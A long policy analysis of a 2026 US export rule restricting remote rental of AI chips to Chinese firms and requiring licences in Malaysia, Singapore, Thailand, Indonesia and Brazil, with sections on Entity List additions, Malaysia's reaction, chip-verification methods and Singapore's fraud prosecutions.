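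The main provision, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that the chips are for a data centre that will provide significant computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. The provision covers data centres anywhere, although Johnson describes it as covering those in embargoed countries.

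The licence requirement can also arise long after the sale. Suppose a neocloud in Johor buys 2,000 H100s to serve Malaysian banks, loses the contract and wants to rent the machines to an AI developer in Beijing. The chips would stay in place, but American rules treat a change of use or user inside a country as a transfer, so the neocloud would need a licence before it switched customers. Morrison Foerster says the requirement applies even to a company that took no part in the original sale.

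An owner also cannot avoid the rule by building the chips into a foreign product. Goods made abroad are normally exempt from American controls if their American content is below a set share of their value. BIS does not allow that exception here, so a server assembled in Johor around a controlled American chip stays under the rule.

The rule has a large exemption for "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user. BIS says these do not pose the same security threat. The exemption could cover much of the ordinary business of companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, but it will be difficult to police. A customer can use the same chips to rank videos and train a language model on the same day, and a neocloud that rents out whole servers may be unable to tell which the customer is doing.

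### What 12,000,000 units of processing performance means

Computing power is "significant" if its total processing performance (TPP) adds up to more than 12,000,000. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, or 95 servers of eight chips each. Those servers would have cost about US$23 million at the prices Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary was paying.

Far fewer current chips are needed to reach the threshold. Each chip in an Nvidia GB300 Blackwell rack has a TPP of about 60,000, so 200 of them are enough. A rack holds 72 chips, so a customer can rent two racks without reaching the threshold, but not three. Three racks would have cost Megaspeed's subsidiary about US$10 million.

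The two limits allow different amounts of training. TPP uses whichever bit length gives the highest result, and the newest Blackwell chips score highest on 4-bit numbers, which developers use mainly to run finished models. On the 16-bit numbers common in training, 200 GB300 chips reach about 500 petaflops and 760 H100s about 750. A customer that wants to train a model without crossing the threshold may therefore get more training done with the older chips.

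Both limits are tiny compared with the clusters that Chinese companies are known to have used or ordered in Malaysia.

| Cluster | Approximate total TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| About 2,400 chips rented by the developer whose engineers carried hard drives to Malaysia, if they were H100s | 38 million | 3 |
| 249 GB300 racks ordered by Megaspeed's subsidiary | 1.1 billion | 90 |
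| 36,000 B200 chips planned for ByteDance at Aolani | 1.3 billion | over 100 |
| DayOne's Nusajaya campus in January 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate | 4.5 billion | 370 |

A Chinese customer could therefore use only about a quarter of 1% of the Nusajaya campus before the requirement applied. Epoch AI's less certain estimate for October 2026 would put the share at about an eighth of 1%. Running 760 H100s takes roughly a megawatt of electricity, and Johor had 1,110 megawatts of operating capacity in August. The threshold leaves room for university projects, small companies and modest commercial services, but any rental large enough to matter to a data centre's finances will probably exceed it.

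### Why linked data centres count together

BIS applies the threshold to "linked data centres" as well as to single ones, because an operator could otherwise put 700 H100s in each of ten buildings, connect them and rent all 7,000 to a Chinese developer. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

This can make the limit too strict or too loose. If a large cloud company runs all its data centres as one network, small Chinese customers in Johor, Tokyo and Frankfurt could together take it over the limit. The law firm suggests that operators consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest. A Chinese developer, on the other hand, could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected neoclouds. It could not easily train one large model across them, because chips constantly exchange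 data during training, but it could run ten smaller experiments or serve a finished model to users.

It is also unclear whether an operator must add its Chinese customers together, because BIS refers in one passage to computing power for "companies" and in another to computing power for "an entity". If 20 unrelated companies each rent 50 H100s, no single customer comes near the threshold, but together they use 1,000. A cautious operator will count all of them. Morrison Foerster advises the industry to consider commenting on the threshold and the method of aggregation.

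### What suppliers and operators have to know

The licence requirement depends on "knowledge" at the time of the transaction. In American export law, this includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge when a company deliberately avoids finding out. A server maker therefore has knowledge if the neocloud mentions that ByteDance is waiting for the machines, even without a signed contract between the neocloud and the Chinese developer.

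BIS also requires chip exporters and data centres to carry out "robust due diligence" on customers, including checks for any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. Under this requirement, a supplier to the developer whose engineers flew to Malaysia would have had to ask who owned the offshore parent of the developer's Kuala Lumpur company.

The neocloud is better placed than its landlord to collect this information, but it also has the most to lose by doing so. BIS is relying on the neocloud's need for more chips to outweigh its reluctance to lose a customer.

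### The deadline for services already running

Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, so their position depends partly on how quickly BIS decides. BIS says it will review applications case by case, which is more open than a presumption of refusal but makes the result hard to predict. Certain shipments already on their way have a separate 30-day allowance.

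An operator that carries on without a licence will "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to a neocloud that expects to buy new chips every year, but a much smaller one to a company that already has all the machines it wants. A cluster of H100s can earn rent for years without another shipment from Nvidia, though it would eventually need spare parts.

The deadline also changes the position of operators that relied on the May 2026 guidance, which NTD reported did not require data centres to stop using the chips they had. Less than six months later, BIS has told data centres serving large Chinese customers that they could lose future supplies if they keep using those chips.

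### Licences for Malaysia and four other countries

Under the second part of the rule, suppliers now need a licence to send AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, or to transfer them between parties within one of these countries, whoever the customer is. This requirement applies to any quantity, unlike the one for remote access, which has a threshold. BIS cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" for all five countries. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

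Buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the licence requirement if the supplier files reports, which Stan describes as monthly. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle can therefore keep equipping their Malaysian data centres without waiting for a licence, while YTL, Aolani and every other buyer without an American parent must wait for one.

The exemption applies only to the requirement for the five countries, so an American company still needs a licence to equip a data centre for large Chinese customers.

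| Situation since 19 November 2026 | Licence because of the remote user? | Licence because of the country? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft buys 5,000 H100s for its own services in Johor | No | No, but the supplier must report |
| Microsoft buys 1,000 H100s in Johor to rent to a Chinese AI developer | Yes | No, but the supplier must report |
| A Malaysian neocloud buys 100 H100s for local customers | No | Yes |
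| The neocloud sells those 100 H100s to another Malaysian company | No | Yes |
| A Japanese operator buys 1,000 H100s to rent to a Chinese AI developer | Yes | No |
| A Japanese operator buys 1,000 H100s to run a Chinese retailer's recommendations | No | No |

Resale within Malaysia, which the country's own Strategic Trade Act does not cover, now needs an American licence. American officials still have no means of their own to detect a resale, but a seller who skips the licence breaks American law before the servers reach a port.

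OpenAI's arrangement with the Australian developer Firmus is harder to classify. Firmus has no American parent, but Morrison Foerster says the exemption covers American end users as well as American recipients of the goods. If OpenAI counts as the end user, chips for its two Malaysian sites might qualify. If it doesn't, OpenAI would have to wait for a licence because it rented from an Australian company.

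A third part of the rule concerns chip factories. Under an earlier rule, a factory must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless it can show otherwise. BIS has now given factories fewer ways to overcome this presumption when the chip's designer is in a country that needs a licence. The change is aimed at companies that might order chips through a designer in, for example, Singapore, and has little to do with data centres in Johor.

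In the rule, BIS also warns host governments that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the American export control system. It may also blacklist foreign companies or temporarily prohibit exports to them. In 2025 Washington asked Malaysia for help without issuing a rule it had drafted. It has now published the penalties it may impose, but has set no deadline for governments to act.

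### Seven companies on the Entity List

On 23 November BIS filed a second rule adding seven companies to the Entity List, with publication due on 25 November. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that the filing came hours after Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) gives the companies and the countries under which BIS listed them:

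- **Singapore:** Megaspeed International, Apex Enterprise Solutions and Swiftdata
- **Malaysia:** Speedmatrix, MSFusion and PT Megaspeed International
- **Thailand:** Megaspeed (Thailand)

Speedmatrix is the Megaspeed subsidiary that ordered servers in Malaysia, and Apex is the Alibaba company that was its main customer. Alibaba itself is not among the seven. The listing covers every item under American export controls, including equipment much less powerful than the semiconductors that *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (Revell, 2026) focuses on. BIS will presume that it should refuse any licence application. This is considerably harsher than the remote access rule, under which operators get a case-by-case review.

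BIS justified the listings by citing a "significant risk" that the companies were "being or becoming involved" in diverting AI chips. As Bot Mutiny points out, this is not a finding that any diversion took place. American law allows officials to list a company because of a risk if they have reasonable cause and specific facts, so they can do so before smuggling is proved, and a listing is not itself proof. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, with the Treasury where appropriate, made the decision.

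The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) named the subsidiaries individually because a rule that would have covered some of them automatically was not in force. The rule, issued in September 2025, extends restrictions to companies that are at least half owned by a listed company. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) suspends it until 10 January 2027. Once the rule applies, a new company owned by Megaspeed would be restricted without being named. The rule extends restrictions only from owner to subsidiary, so it would not cover Alibaba through Apex.

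Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, disputed one of the three entries listed under Malaysia. It said that only Speedmatrix and MSFusion were Malaysian, and that PT Megaspeed International was neither an entity in Malaysia nor a data centre operator or tenant there (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms*). MITI is very probably right that the company is not Malaysian, since Tan identifies it as an Indonesian subsidiary and "PT" is the usual abbreviation for an Indonesian limited company. BIS may have made a mistake, or it may have used a Malaysian address for the company, since the Entity List groups companies by address.

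The country heading makes little difference to a supplier, who has to check the company's name wherever it operates. But it makes Malaysia appear to have three offenders and Indonesia none, when apparently Malaysia has two and Indonesia has one.

### Does the rule close the rental route?

The best argument for the rule is that the old rules made little sense. Since November 2023 a Chinese company had needed a licence to buy a single H100 for its own data centre in Johor, but it could rent thousands of them from a neocloud nearby. It could train the same models either way and take them back to China. BIS argues that such models could help to develop weapons or carry out cyber-espionage and disinformation campaigns. If that risk justifies restricting purchases, it seems to justify restricting rentals of the same size too.

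One could reply that renting chips to Chinese companies is safer for the United States than exporting them. Chips in Johor remain outside China, and a neocloud can cut off a customer's access in minutes, while chips delivered to Shanghai cannot be recovered. The argument is stronger because Washington has approved the export of nearly 880,000 AI chips to Chinese companies. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said that its policy of considering such exports was necessary to secure the benefits of American leadership in AI. It now cites national security to justify restricting the rental of some of the same chips.

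The two policies are compatible if officials want to review each large supply of computing power to China, whatever form it takes. Both now involve licences and case-by-case decisions. But a Chinese company may still find it easier to get permission for H200s in Shanghai than to rent them in Johor, and that result is hard to defend on security grounds.

The rule does not control a model once it has been trained. BIS removed a special export category for the weights of advanced AI models when it formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule. A developer that finishes training before its neocloud loses access can download the weights to China and keep using them.

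### Can BIS enforce it?

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) identifies problems with enforcement capacity, compliance costs and the choice of countries. BIS already had a relatively small budget and outdated technology. It must now also process applications for some of Asia's busiest data centre markets, assess existing rentals before February and verify customers' identities.

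The exemption for American buyers reduces the number of licence applications, probably by a good deal, but it puts other buyers at a disadvantage. If two companies ordered the same servers for neighbouring buildings in Johor, the one with an American parent company would receive them without waiting for a licence. For a Malaysian neocloud with a loan to repay and customers waiting, a delay of several months could be nearly as damaging as a refusal.

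The destination requirement is easier to enforce because Nvidia and the large server makers know where they are sending their products and have strong reasons to obey American law. Remote use is much harder to check because the evidence consists of ownership records, login accounts and workloads held by foreign companies. BIS can demand this information from operators that apply for a licence, but it is much less likely to get it from those that do not.

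### Why these five countries?

Public evidence supports the inclusion of Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. American prosecutors have described smuggling routes through all three, and the Gigabyte rack found in Shanghai had apparently been shipped to Malaysia. There is less evidence for including Indonesia, though Megaspeed has a subsidiary there. Brazil is far from any of these routes, and its inclusion is hard to explain from public evidence.

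Taiwan's omission is more surprising, because many of the servers in the Supermicro case went there before they reached Southeast Asia. But much AI hardware is made in Taiwan, and a licence requirement could have disrupted production as well as smuggling. Exports to the United Arab Emirates, which Reuters' source had named as another smuggling route, already needed licences under the older country groups.

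Smugglers could order through a country outside the list. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to counter this, but officials would first have to notice the new route, and prosecutions so far have usually come a year or more after the shipments. The remote access requirement is less vulnerable to rerouting because it applies everywhere.

### Were the earlier rentals legal?

BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions strengthen Morrison Foerster's doubts about BIS's current claims about earlier rentals. Wiley concludes from the opinions that, before the new rule, American controls did not bar data centres from offering remote access to customers in places where sending the chips would have required a licence.

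Wiley's conclusion concerns the service, not the purchase of the chips, so it gives little protection to a company such as Speedmatrix, whose server orders closely matched its contracts with Apex.

The uncertainty puts operators in an awkward position before the February deadline. To apply for a licence, they will presumably have to tell BIS whom they have been serving, with which chips and since when. If BIS believes the original purchases were illegal, it could use the application as evidence against them. Some operators may decide it is safer to end their Chinese contracts and say nothing to BIS.

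### Could it push customers towards Chinese chips?

The new rule makes David Sacks's 2025 warning about Huawei relevant again, because it creates reasons to consider Chinese chips. Chinese tenants in Johor could ask for servers with Huawei's Ascend chips, and landlords that lose tenants using Nvidia chips would have empty halls with power and cooling available. Buyers in the five countries might also look for a supplier that does not depend on Washington's decisions.

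Evidence from 2025 suggests that Nvidia's chips would be hard to replace. One Chinese developer sent engineers abroad with suitcases of hard drives to use them, and Alibaba's subsidiary committed billions of dollars to rent them. The companies would hardly have done this if enough equally good Chinese chips had been available at home. Malaysia's own Huawei project started with eight Ascend chips. Chinese chips may have improved since 2025, but Huawei would need enough to supply both Malaysia and its customers in China.

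The risk is therefore greater over several years than in early 2027. It is also greater for running finished models than for training new ones, because a company can move a finished model to different chips more easily than it can rebuild its training software.

### The effect on Chinese AI developers

To stay within the law, a Chinese developer that rents a large cluster abroad can now ask its provider to apply for a licence, keep each rental below the threshold, limit the work to recommendations, or move to chips inside China. None of these options fully replaces a cluster of thousands of Blackwell chips.

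A company that stays below the threshold can still do some serious work. DeepSeek says the final training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate about as fast as H100s. At that rate, 760 H100s would need about five months, ignoring the slower links between H800s. DeepSeek's figure excludes earlier experiments, and developers have since moved to larger training runs. A company limited to 760 H100s could probably reproduce a good model from 2024, but it would struggle to keep up with the leading developers of 2026.

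Licensed imports offer far more computing power. If most of the nearly 880,000 chips that Washington has approved are similar to the H200, their total TPP would be about ten times that of the cluster ByteDance planned to use in Malaysia. A developer that receives some of these chips may be able to use them in China in place of its rented H100s or H200s. But some of the approved chips may never arrive, and the approvals do not include Blackwell chips. The rule should therefore do the most harm to developers that were counting on Blackwell clusters in Southeast Asia.

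ByteDance and Alibaba have more ways to adapt than a small AI company. They run large recommendation systems, which are exempt, and they have the money to build elsewhere. Alibaba is also affected by the blacklisting of Apex, whose agreement with Megaspeed was due to run until March 2028. The Entity List controls goods, software and technology, so it does not clearly forbid a data centre from renting computing power to Apex. But Megaspeed can no longer expect new servers or American spare parts, and few other suppliers will want to replace it.

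Smaller developers are more likely to lose access altogether or hide who they are. A company that already used a Malaysian front to rent 300 servers could set up another with a less obvious connection to China. The new rule increases the incentive for such concealment, as the controls on hardware did for smuggling.

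## Malaysia's response in November and December 2026

On 10 November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Ghani, said the government was not investigating Speedmatrix, the Malaysian subsidiary of the neocloud Megaspeed. Washington then published its licence rule and blacklisted Speedmatrix, and two weeks after the minister's statement his ministry, MITI, was having data centres advised not to serve the company. Malaysia passed no new law in that time, and in early December its main plan for monitoring data centres was still a proposal. Banks and investors had reacted within days.

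### From no investigation to a warning

Johari first commented just after the weekend when news broke of the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and Megaspeed's founder. He said Malaysia had no credible evidence against Speedmatrix and no formal request from a foreign authority.

On 12 November he said the government was considering a law to monitor data centres and their chips, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. He wanted to make sure that restricted chips entered Malaysia for use there and not for re-export. He still had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix. If the company had bought chips for its own data centres, he said, "I cannot see what law that we need to use". This fairly described Malaysian law, since the permit rule of July 2025 covers only chips that leave or pass through the country,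 but he was assuming that the chips were still in the data centres.

The next day MITI was more careful, saying that it was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported chips and, if so, whether they had done so lawfully. It also said that its visits to Speedmatrix's sites had not cleared the company. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said the same day that there was no indication that Megaspeed had moved Nvidia chips out through Malaysia. He added that Malaysia would cooperate with Singapore and the United States, although neither had made a formal request, Teoh reports.

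By 18 November Washington had announced the licence rule, and Johari said that data centre operators should comply with it. He told Reuters that the rule would give investors "clear direction", according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He also had questions about licensing and about services that data centres provide to third parties. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that officials were raising these with the US Embassy and American trade representatives. MITI would inform all 117 approved data centre projects once Washington officially communicated the requirements. But the rule was already public and took effect the next day, so operators could not safely wait to hear from MITI. Johari's questions were reasonable, as American law firms also found parts of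 the rule unclear.

Reuters reported in the same article that Malaysia was investigating Megaspeed's local unit, six days after Johari had said it had no plans to. Reuters may have meant the customs checks, because Malaysia is not known to have announced a separate investigation. Johari still said he had received no evidence of illegal re-exports. He said, "We cannot simply accuse," and wanted to know who had re-exported the chips and to see their shipping manifests before acting.

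MITI responded to the American blacklist within about a day. On 24 November it said that the investment authority, MIDA, would tell operators to refuse the seven listed companies hosting, floor space or any other service. Malaysiakini's *Mida orders data centre operators to block seven US-blacklisted entities* (2026) calls this an order, while CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) and Tan call it advice. "Advice" seems more accurate because, although MITI threatened action against anyone who had broken the law, serving a company on an American blacklist is not known to be an offence in Malaysia. Operators may follow the advice anyway, since MIDA handles the tax incentives that many of them want.

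Malaysia also advised landlords not to lease empty halls to Speedmatrix, which the American Entity List does not clearly prohibit. In the trade agreement it signed in 2025 but never ratified, Malaysia had promised to cooperate in restricting deals with companies on the Entity List. It has now done so voluntarily, at least for these seven companies.

The government continued to plan for growth. According to The Straits Times, the energy ministry forecast on 26 November that national electricity demand would more than double between 2027 and 2050, to 49,800 megawatts, partly because of data centres. Malaysia is not known to have adopted any further chip measure by early December.

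### What operators would have to disclose

Under the proposed law, companies planning data centres would tell the government who would operate them, where they would be and how many AI chips they would bring in. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*, citing the newspaper Malay Mail, adds that operators would report their electricity use, which officials could compare with the number of chips.

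The government also plans to charge operators for power they reserve but do not use. Johari told parliament about this plan in October, before the November scandal, according to The Star's *Data centres must pay for unused power allocations, says Johari* (2026). Malaysia already collects some of the other information. Operators declare their expected power demand for each year in their electricity contracts, and new data centres need approval from the Data Centre Task Force, according to w.media's *Malaysia tightens rules to prevent ‘phantom’ power demand by data centers*. The chip count would be the most important addition, because Malaysia has no register showing which chips should be in which building.

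The count's usefulness will depend on details that the government has not settled publicly. If operators reported totals without serial numbers, they could hide missing H100s by replacing them with machines bought elsewhere. A single declaration on arrival would soon be out of date unless operators also had to report sales and moves within Malaysia. It is also unclear whether the law would apply to existing data centres. As of November, 55 of the 117 approved projects were operating, according to The Business Times. If only new applicants had to report, officials would still have no count for those 55.

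On 24 November Johari said operators would not have to declare chips that American export controls do not cover, according to The Star's *Johari* (2026). The exemption would spare them from listing thousands of ordinary graphics cards, but it would also mean that the United States could change what operators in Malaysia must declare by changing its export control thresholds.

The proposal, as Johari has described it, would not require operators to name their end users or say what those users are computing. An operator with 5,000 Blackwell chips in Johor, for example, would file the same declaration whether a Malaysian bank was using them to detect fraud or a Chinese developer was using them to train a language model. Under the American rule, the second use would need a remote access licence. MITI could therefore have a complete and truthful declaration and still not know whether the operator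 was complying with the American rule, as Johari had told it to.

Johari also said on 24 November that MITI did not yet have details from operators about their customers in China. The word "yet" may mean the ministry intends to get them. To be useful, the details would have to include each customer's ultimate owner and how much computing power the customer used.

### Can electricity use reveal missing chips?

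Comparing electricity use with declared chips would work best when the servers never arrive. In the Singapore fraud case, Malaysia found no evidence that US$390 million of servers had reached the data centre that had supposedly bought them. At the prices in other cases, that sum would buy roughly 1,400 to 1,600 servers, or 11,000 to 13,000 chips. They would draw about 15 megawatts at full load, so a building that claimed to be running them but used almost no electricity would be easy to spot.

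It is much harder to notice when a working data centre loses some of its chips. A site with 10,000 H100s needs about 13 megawatts at full load, and removing 1,000 of them would cut that by about 1.3 megawatts. But if customers run fewer jobs and use falls from 80% to 65% of the maximum, demand drops by about 2 megawatts with every chip still in place. Tom's Hardware makes a similar criticism, noting that chips' real power use varies and that the plan lacks physical audits.

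Low electricity use is also normal in Malaysian data centres. *Data centres consume only about half of declared power capacity* (Choy, 2025) reported that they were using less than half of the electricity demand they had declared. Officials saw this as a sign of speculative applications, not smuggling. The new comparison could be more precise, because declared demand is not a count of installed chips. Even so, inspectors could not treat low consumption as proof that chips were missing, and electricity use would not show who was renting them.

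### What else the government could check

Avellar and Grunewald rate ten ways of verifying where AI chips are, who has them and what they are used for. The ratings are their own judgments rather than test results, and they wrote the paper mainly for American regulators. Malaysian officials have some advantages over those regulators because they control the customs records and can get legal authority to enter buildings.

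| Check | What Malaysia could learn | Effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import and shipping records | Whether the paperwork for a chip is consistent | Low | Companies can forge documents |
| On-site inspections | Whether the expected chips are in the racks | High | Inspectors need a list and a lot of time |
| Live video inspections | The same, at lower cost | Medium | Staff can stage or fake the video |
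| Recalling random chips | Whether the owner can quickly produce a particular chip | High | Officials need a register, and owners can swap serial numbers |
| Location checks by response time | Whether a running chip is where it should be | High | Chips in storage or transit do not respond |
| Checks on customers' ownership | Who is behind a buyer or tenant | Medium | Records may be incomplete |
| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Whether the declared use is plausible | Low | A front company can invent a suitable business |
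| Audits of rented computing power | How much each customer has used | Medium | Customers can split their work among providers |

Shipping records are the obvious place to start because Malaysian customs already has many of them. Officials could match imports of AI servers with the addresses of data centres and ask about deliveries to companies that have no data centre. Smugglers could defeat this check by misdescribing the cargo, as the shippers at Kuala Lumpur airport did, so it is mainly useful for deciding where to inspect.

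Inspectors could check a random sample instead of every chip. If 10% of the chips on a list were missing, a sample of 29 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% were missing, inspectors would need to check about 300 for the same chance. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to make sure that machines work and to look for altered labels, because the Supermicro defendants allegedly used dummy servers. Inspectors would learn far less if the operator, rather than the inspectors, chose the racks.

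An alternative is to ask an owner to hand over randomly chosen chips within 24 to 48 hours. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that owners send them to an American embassy or trade office, and that the United States start with Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. The extra work would be modest, because data centres already know how to swap faulty chips. In one fleet of 1,056 A100 and H100 chips, technicians replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. Malaysia might object to its companies delivering equipment to a foreign embassy, but MITI could run a similar scheme from its own offices.

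Location checks would be cheap by the industry's standards. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under US$1 million to develop the chip software and US$2.5 million to US$12.5 million a year for a network of trusted servers. The higher annual figure is about what Megaspeed's subsidiary was paying for four Blackwell racks. A trusted server sends a chip a message that only that chip can answer correctly and times the reply. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within two or three milliseconds cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because even at the speed of light a message would take at least 17 milliseconds to get there and back.

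A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it travel faster than light. But a smuggler who controlled one of the trusted servers could falsify the timing, and a chip that does not answer might be broken, switched off or on a ship. Researchers have made a basic version of this check work on H100s, and Nvidia is developing its own for Blackwell chips. Malaysia would depend on Nvidia for the software, but it could require data centres to take part before approving them.

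None of these location methods would help with renting, so officials would need to combine ownership checks with audits. An auditor can estimate how much computing a customer has used from the number of chips, their maximum speed, and how long and how heavily the customer used them. A neocloud's billing and usage records already contain most of this information. But a developer could rent from several neoclouds, so officials would have to compare the neoclouds' records to find the developer's total.

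Ownership can be easy to check. Tan reports that Malaysian company filings show Megaspeed is the parent of Speedmatrix. Checks are harder when ownership traces back to an offshore company, as it did for the Chinese developer whose engineers carried hard drives to Malaysia.

Avellar and Grunewald also draw a lesson from nuclear inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency used to focus on the facilities that governments declared, which is partly why it failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme before the early 1990s. Malaysia could make the same mistake by checking only registered data centres. The 102 servers that customs seized in 2026 were in an airport free trade zone, where a data centre inspector would have had no reason to look.

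A serial-number register and random inspections would therefore be the most useful additions against smuggling, as long as customs also kept checking cargo. To address renting, Malaysia would need to add customer disclosure to the proposed law.

### Banks, investors and landlords

Banks had reacted before the American rule was published. Banking executives told Teoh that by 13 November banks had paused about half of all financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centres. They expected delays of up to six months while waiting for clarity from Washington. One executive said that once the United States opens an investigation into a company, "no lender will touch you".

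The estimate comes from unnamed executives, and Teoh does not report the number or value of the deals. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) reports that the industry already faced questions about financing and returns, so American pressure may not have caused all of the delays. Still, the executives' worry makes commercial sense, because a lender to a neocloud expects rent from the chips to repay the loan, and the neocloud cannot earn that rent if the chips do not arrive.

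YTL Power, whose data centre arm had leased space to Speedmatrix, lost an eighth of its market value, or RM5.5 billion (about US$1.3 billion), between 10 and 13 November. The fall exceeded the US$897 million that Megaspeed's agreement with YTL was worth over seven years, so investors were probably worried about more than the loss of one tenant. YTL is also an Nvidia cloud partner, and losing access to new chips would damage its plans more than losing a tenant would.

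DayOne, the operator of the large Nusajaya campus, is moving to end Speedmatrix's lease on 18 megawatts of capacity. It began telling lenders of this on 24 November, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. MITI's advice came on the same day, so it may have had some influence. But DayOne was also considering a share listing in the United States and needed to keep its lenders' confidence. At the colocation prices YTL and GDS were charging, 18 megawatts would bring in about US$24–29 million a year, a small sum for an operator worth billions.

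Ending the lease could lead to smuggling. If the hall is full, its 18 megawatts could power nearly 14,000 H100s. Speedmatrix would have to move its machines, and other landlords now have good reason to refuse them. The blacklisted company might then be tempted to sell its idle chips to a smuggler. Malaysia could reduce this risk by recording serial numbers before the servers leave and checking where they go, but its advice to operators is not known to include either step.

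Mustaffa found that some projects could still get funding. Samuel Tan, the Johor property consultant, said that funders had become more selective and that projects relying heavily on Chinese customers could struggle to raise money. People in the industry expected data centres with established customers and a wider range of services to suffer less.

American tenants are exempt from the new country licence, so landlords can be more confident that they will fill a building. The Business Times has described the American rules as tilting Malaysia's data centres towards American giants. That is plausible, but there is little evidence yet that American tenants are replacing Chinese ones. OpenAI's agreement for two Malaysian sites dates from September, two months before the rule. No American company is publicly known to have taken over space from a departing Chinese tenant.

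### Markets acted faster than the government

Private companies acted faster and more forcefully than the Malaysian government. Banks had already stopped work on loans by 13 November, when MITI announced checks and the prime minister promised to collaborate. Banks could stop construction by withholding loans, while MIDA could only advise operators to turn away seven companies.

But lenders were trying to avoid American penalties, not find smuggled chips. They may have paused harmless projects along with risky ones, and they could resume lending to both once Washington's rules became clearer. Banks also have no power to search warehouses or compare export declarations with a list of serial numbers, so Malaysia could not leave those checks to the market.

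### Malaysia's case for restraint

The best argument for Malaysia's caution is that renting chips to Chinese companies did not break Malaysian law. Punishing companies for something the government had allowed would worry investors of every nationality. It was reasonable for Johari to tell operators to follow the American rule while leaving the Americans to enforce it. The argument is less convincing for the companies that MITI advised operators to shut out, because they face a serious commercial penalty even though Malaysia has made no finding against them.

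Malaysia could also fairly complain that Washington had not given it evidence. Singapore complained on 12 November that it had received limited information or assistance from the United States in a 2025 investigation that included Megaspeed. If American officials want Malaysia to prosecute someone, they will probably have to share what they know.

The lack of a formal request is a weaker reason not to investigate, because MITI does not need Washington's permission to enforce Malaysian export law. Johari wanted to see the manifests that exporters had submitted, but exporters presumably submit them to Malaysian customs, so his government should be able to find many of them itself. If the shippers used false descriptions, it might not find them, but waiting for the shippers to come forward would not help.

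Anwar argued that Malaysia is "a trading nation" that welcomes investment and wants companies to follow the rules. The country has a lot to lose by taking sides. Mustaffa reports that in the first nine months of 2026 the United States accounted for about RM60 billion of approved foreign investment, and China and Singapore for around RM38 billion each. Neutrality is a good reason not to copy every American restriction on Chinese companies, but it doesn't justify ignoring smuggling, which Malaysia says it opposes whoever the buyer is.

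Malaysia could gather and act on its own evidence about the Blackwell rack found in Shanghai, which its manufacturer, Gigabyte, has linked to a Malaysian customer. MITI could ask Gigabyte for the customer's name, find the import declaration and ask the customer where the rack went. By early December the ministry was not publicly known to have done so.

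## Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia under the same pressure

The American licence rule of November 2026 applies to Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia as it does to Malaysia, but the four governments have approached AI chips differently. Malaysia wrote a permit rule, while Singapore has mostly relied on prosecuting people who lie about where servers are going. Indonesian police are looking into Megaspeed at the FBI's request. In Thailand, public discussion has centred on how the American rule will hurt the country's planned data centres.

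### Singapore's position on foreign export controls

Singapore does not enforce another country's unilateral export controls, a position its Ministry of Home Affairs restated on 12 November 2026 in *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd*. Singapore still expects companies there to take such controls into account, and it objects when they use "fraud or dishonest practices" to get around them.

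Singapore's export law, the Strategic Goods (Control) Act, resembles Malaysia's. It requires permits for goods on a list drawn from international agreements, and a catch-all control covers other goods that may support weapons of mass destruction. The American thresholds for AI chips do not come from any such agreement, so a shipment can break American law without breaking Singapore's export law.

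Prosecutors in Singapore have used fraud law instead. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs, they charged four individuals and four companies between February 2025 and July 2026 with offences that included fraud over server purchases. The individuals presumably include the three men charged in February 2025. The offences carry up to 20 years in prison, and prosecutors do not have to show any link to weapons.

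To prove fraud, Singapore's prosecutors have to show dishonesty. A neocloud that tells its supplier the truth, installs the servers and rents them to a Chinese developer has not committed fraud. Singapore's approach can punish some smugglers, but it hardly affects renting.

### Why Nvidia bills so much to Singapore

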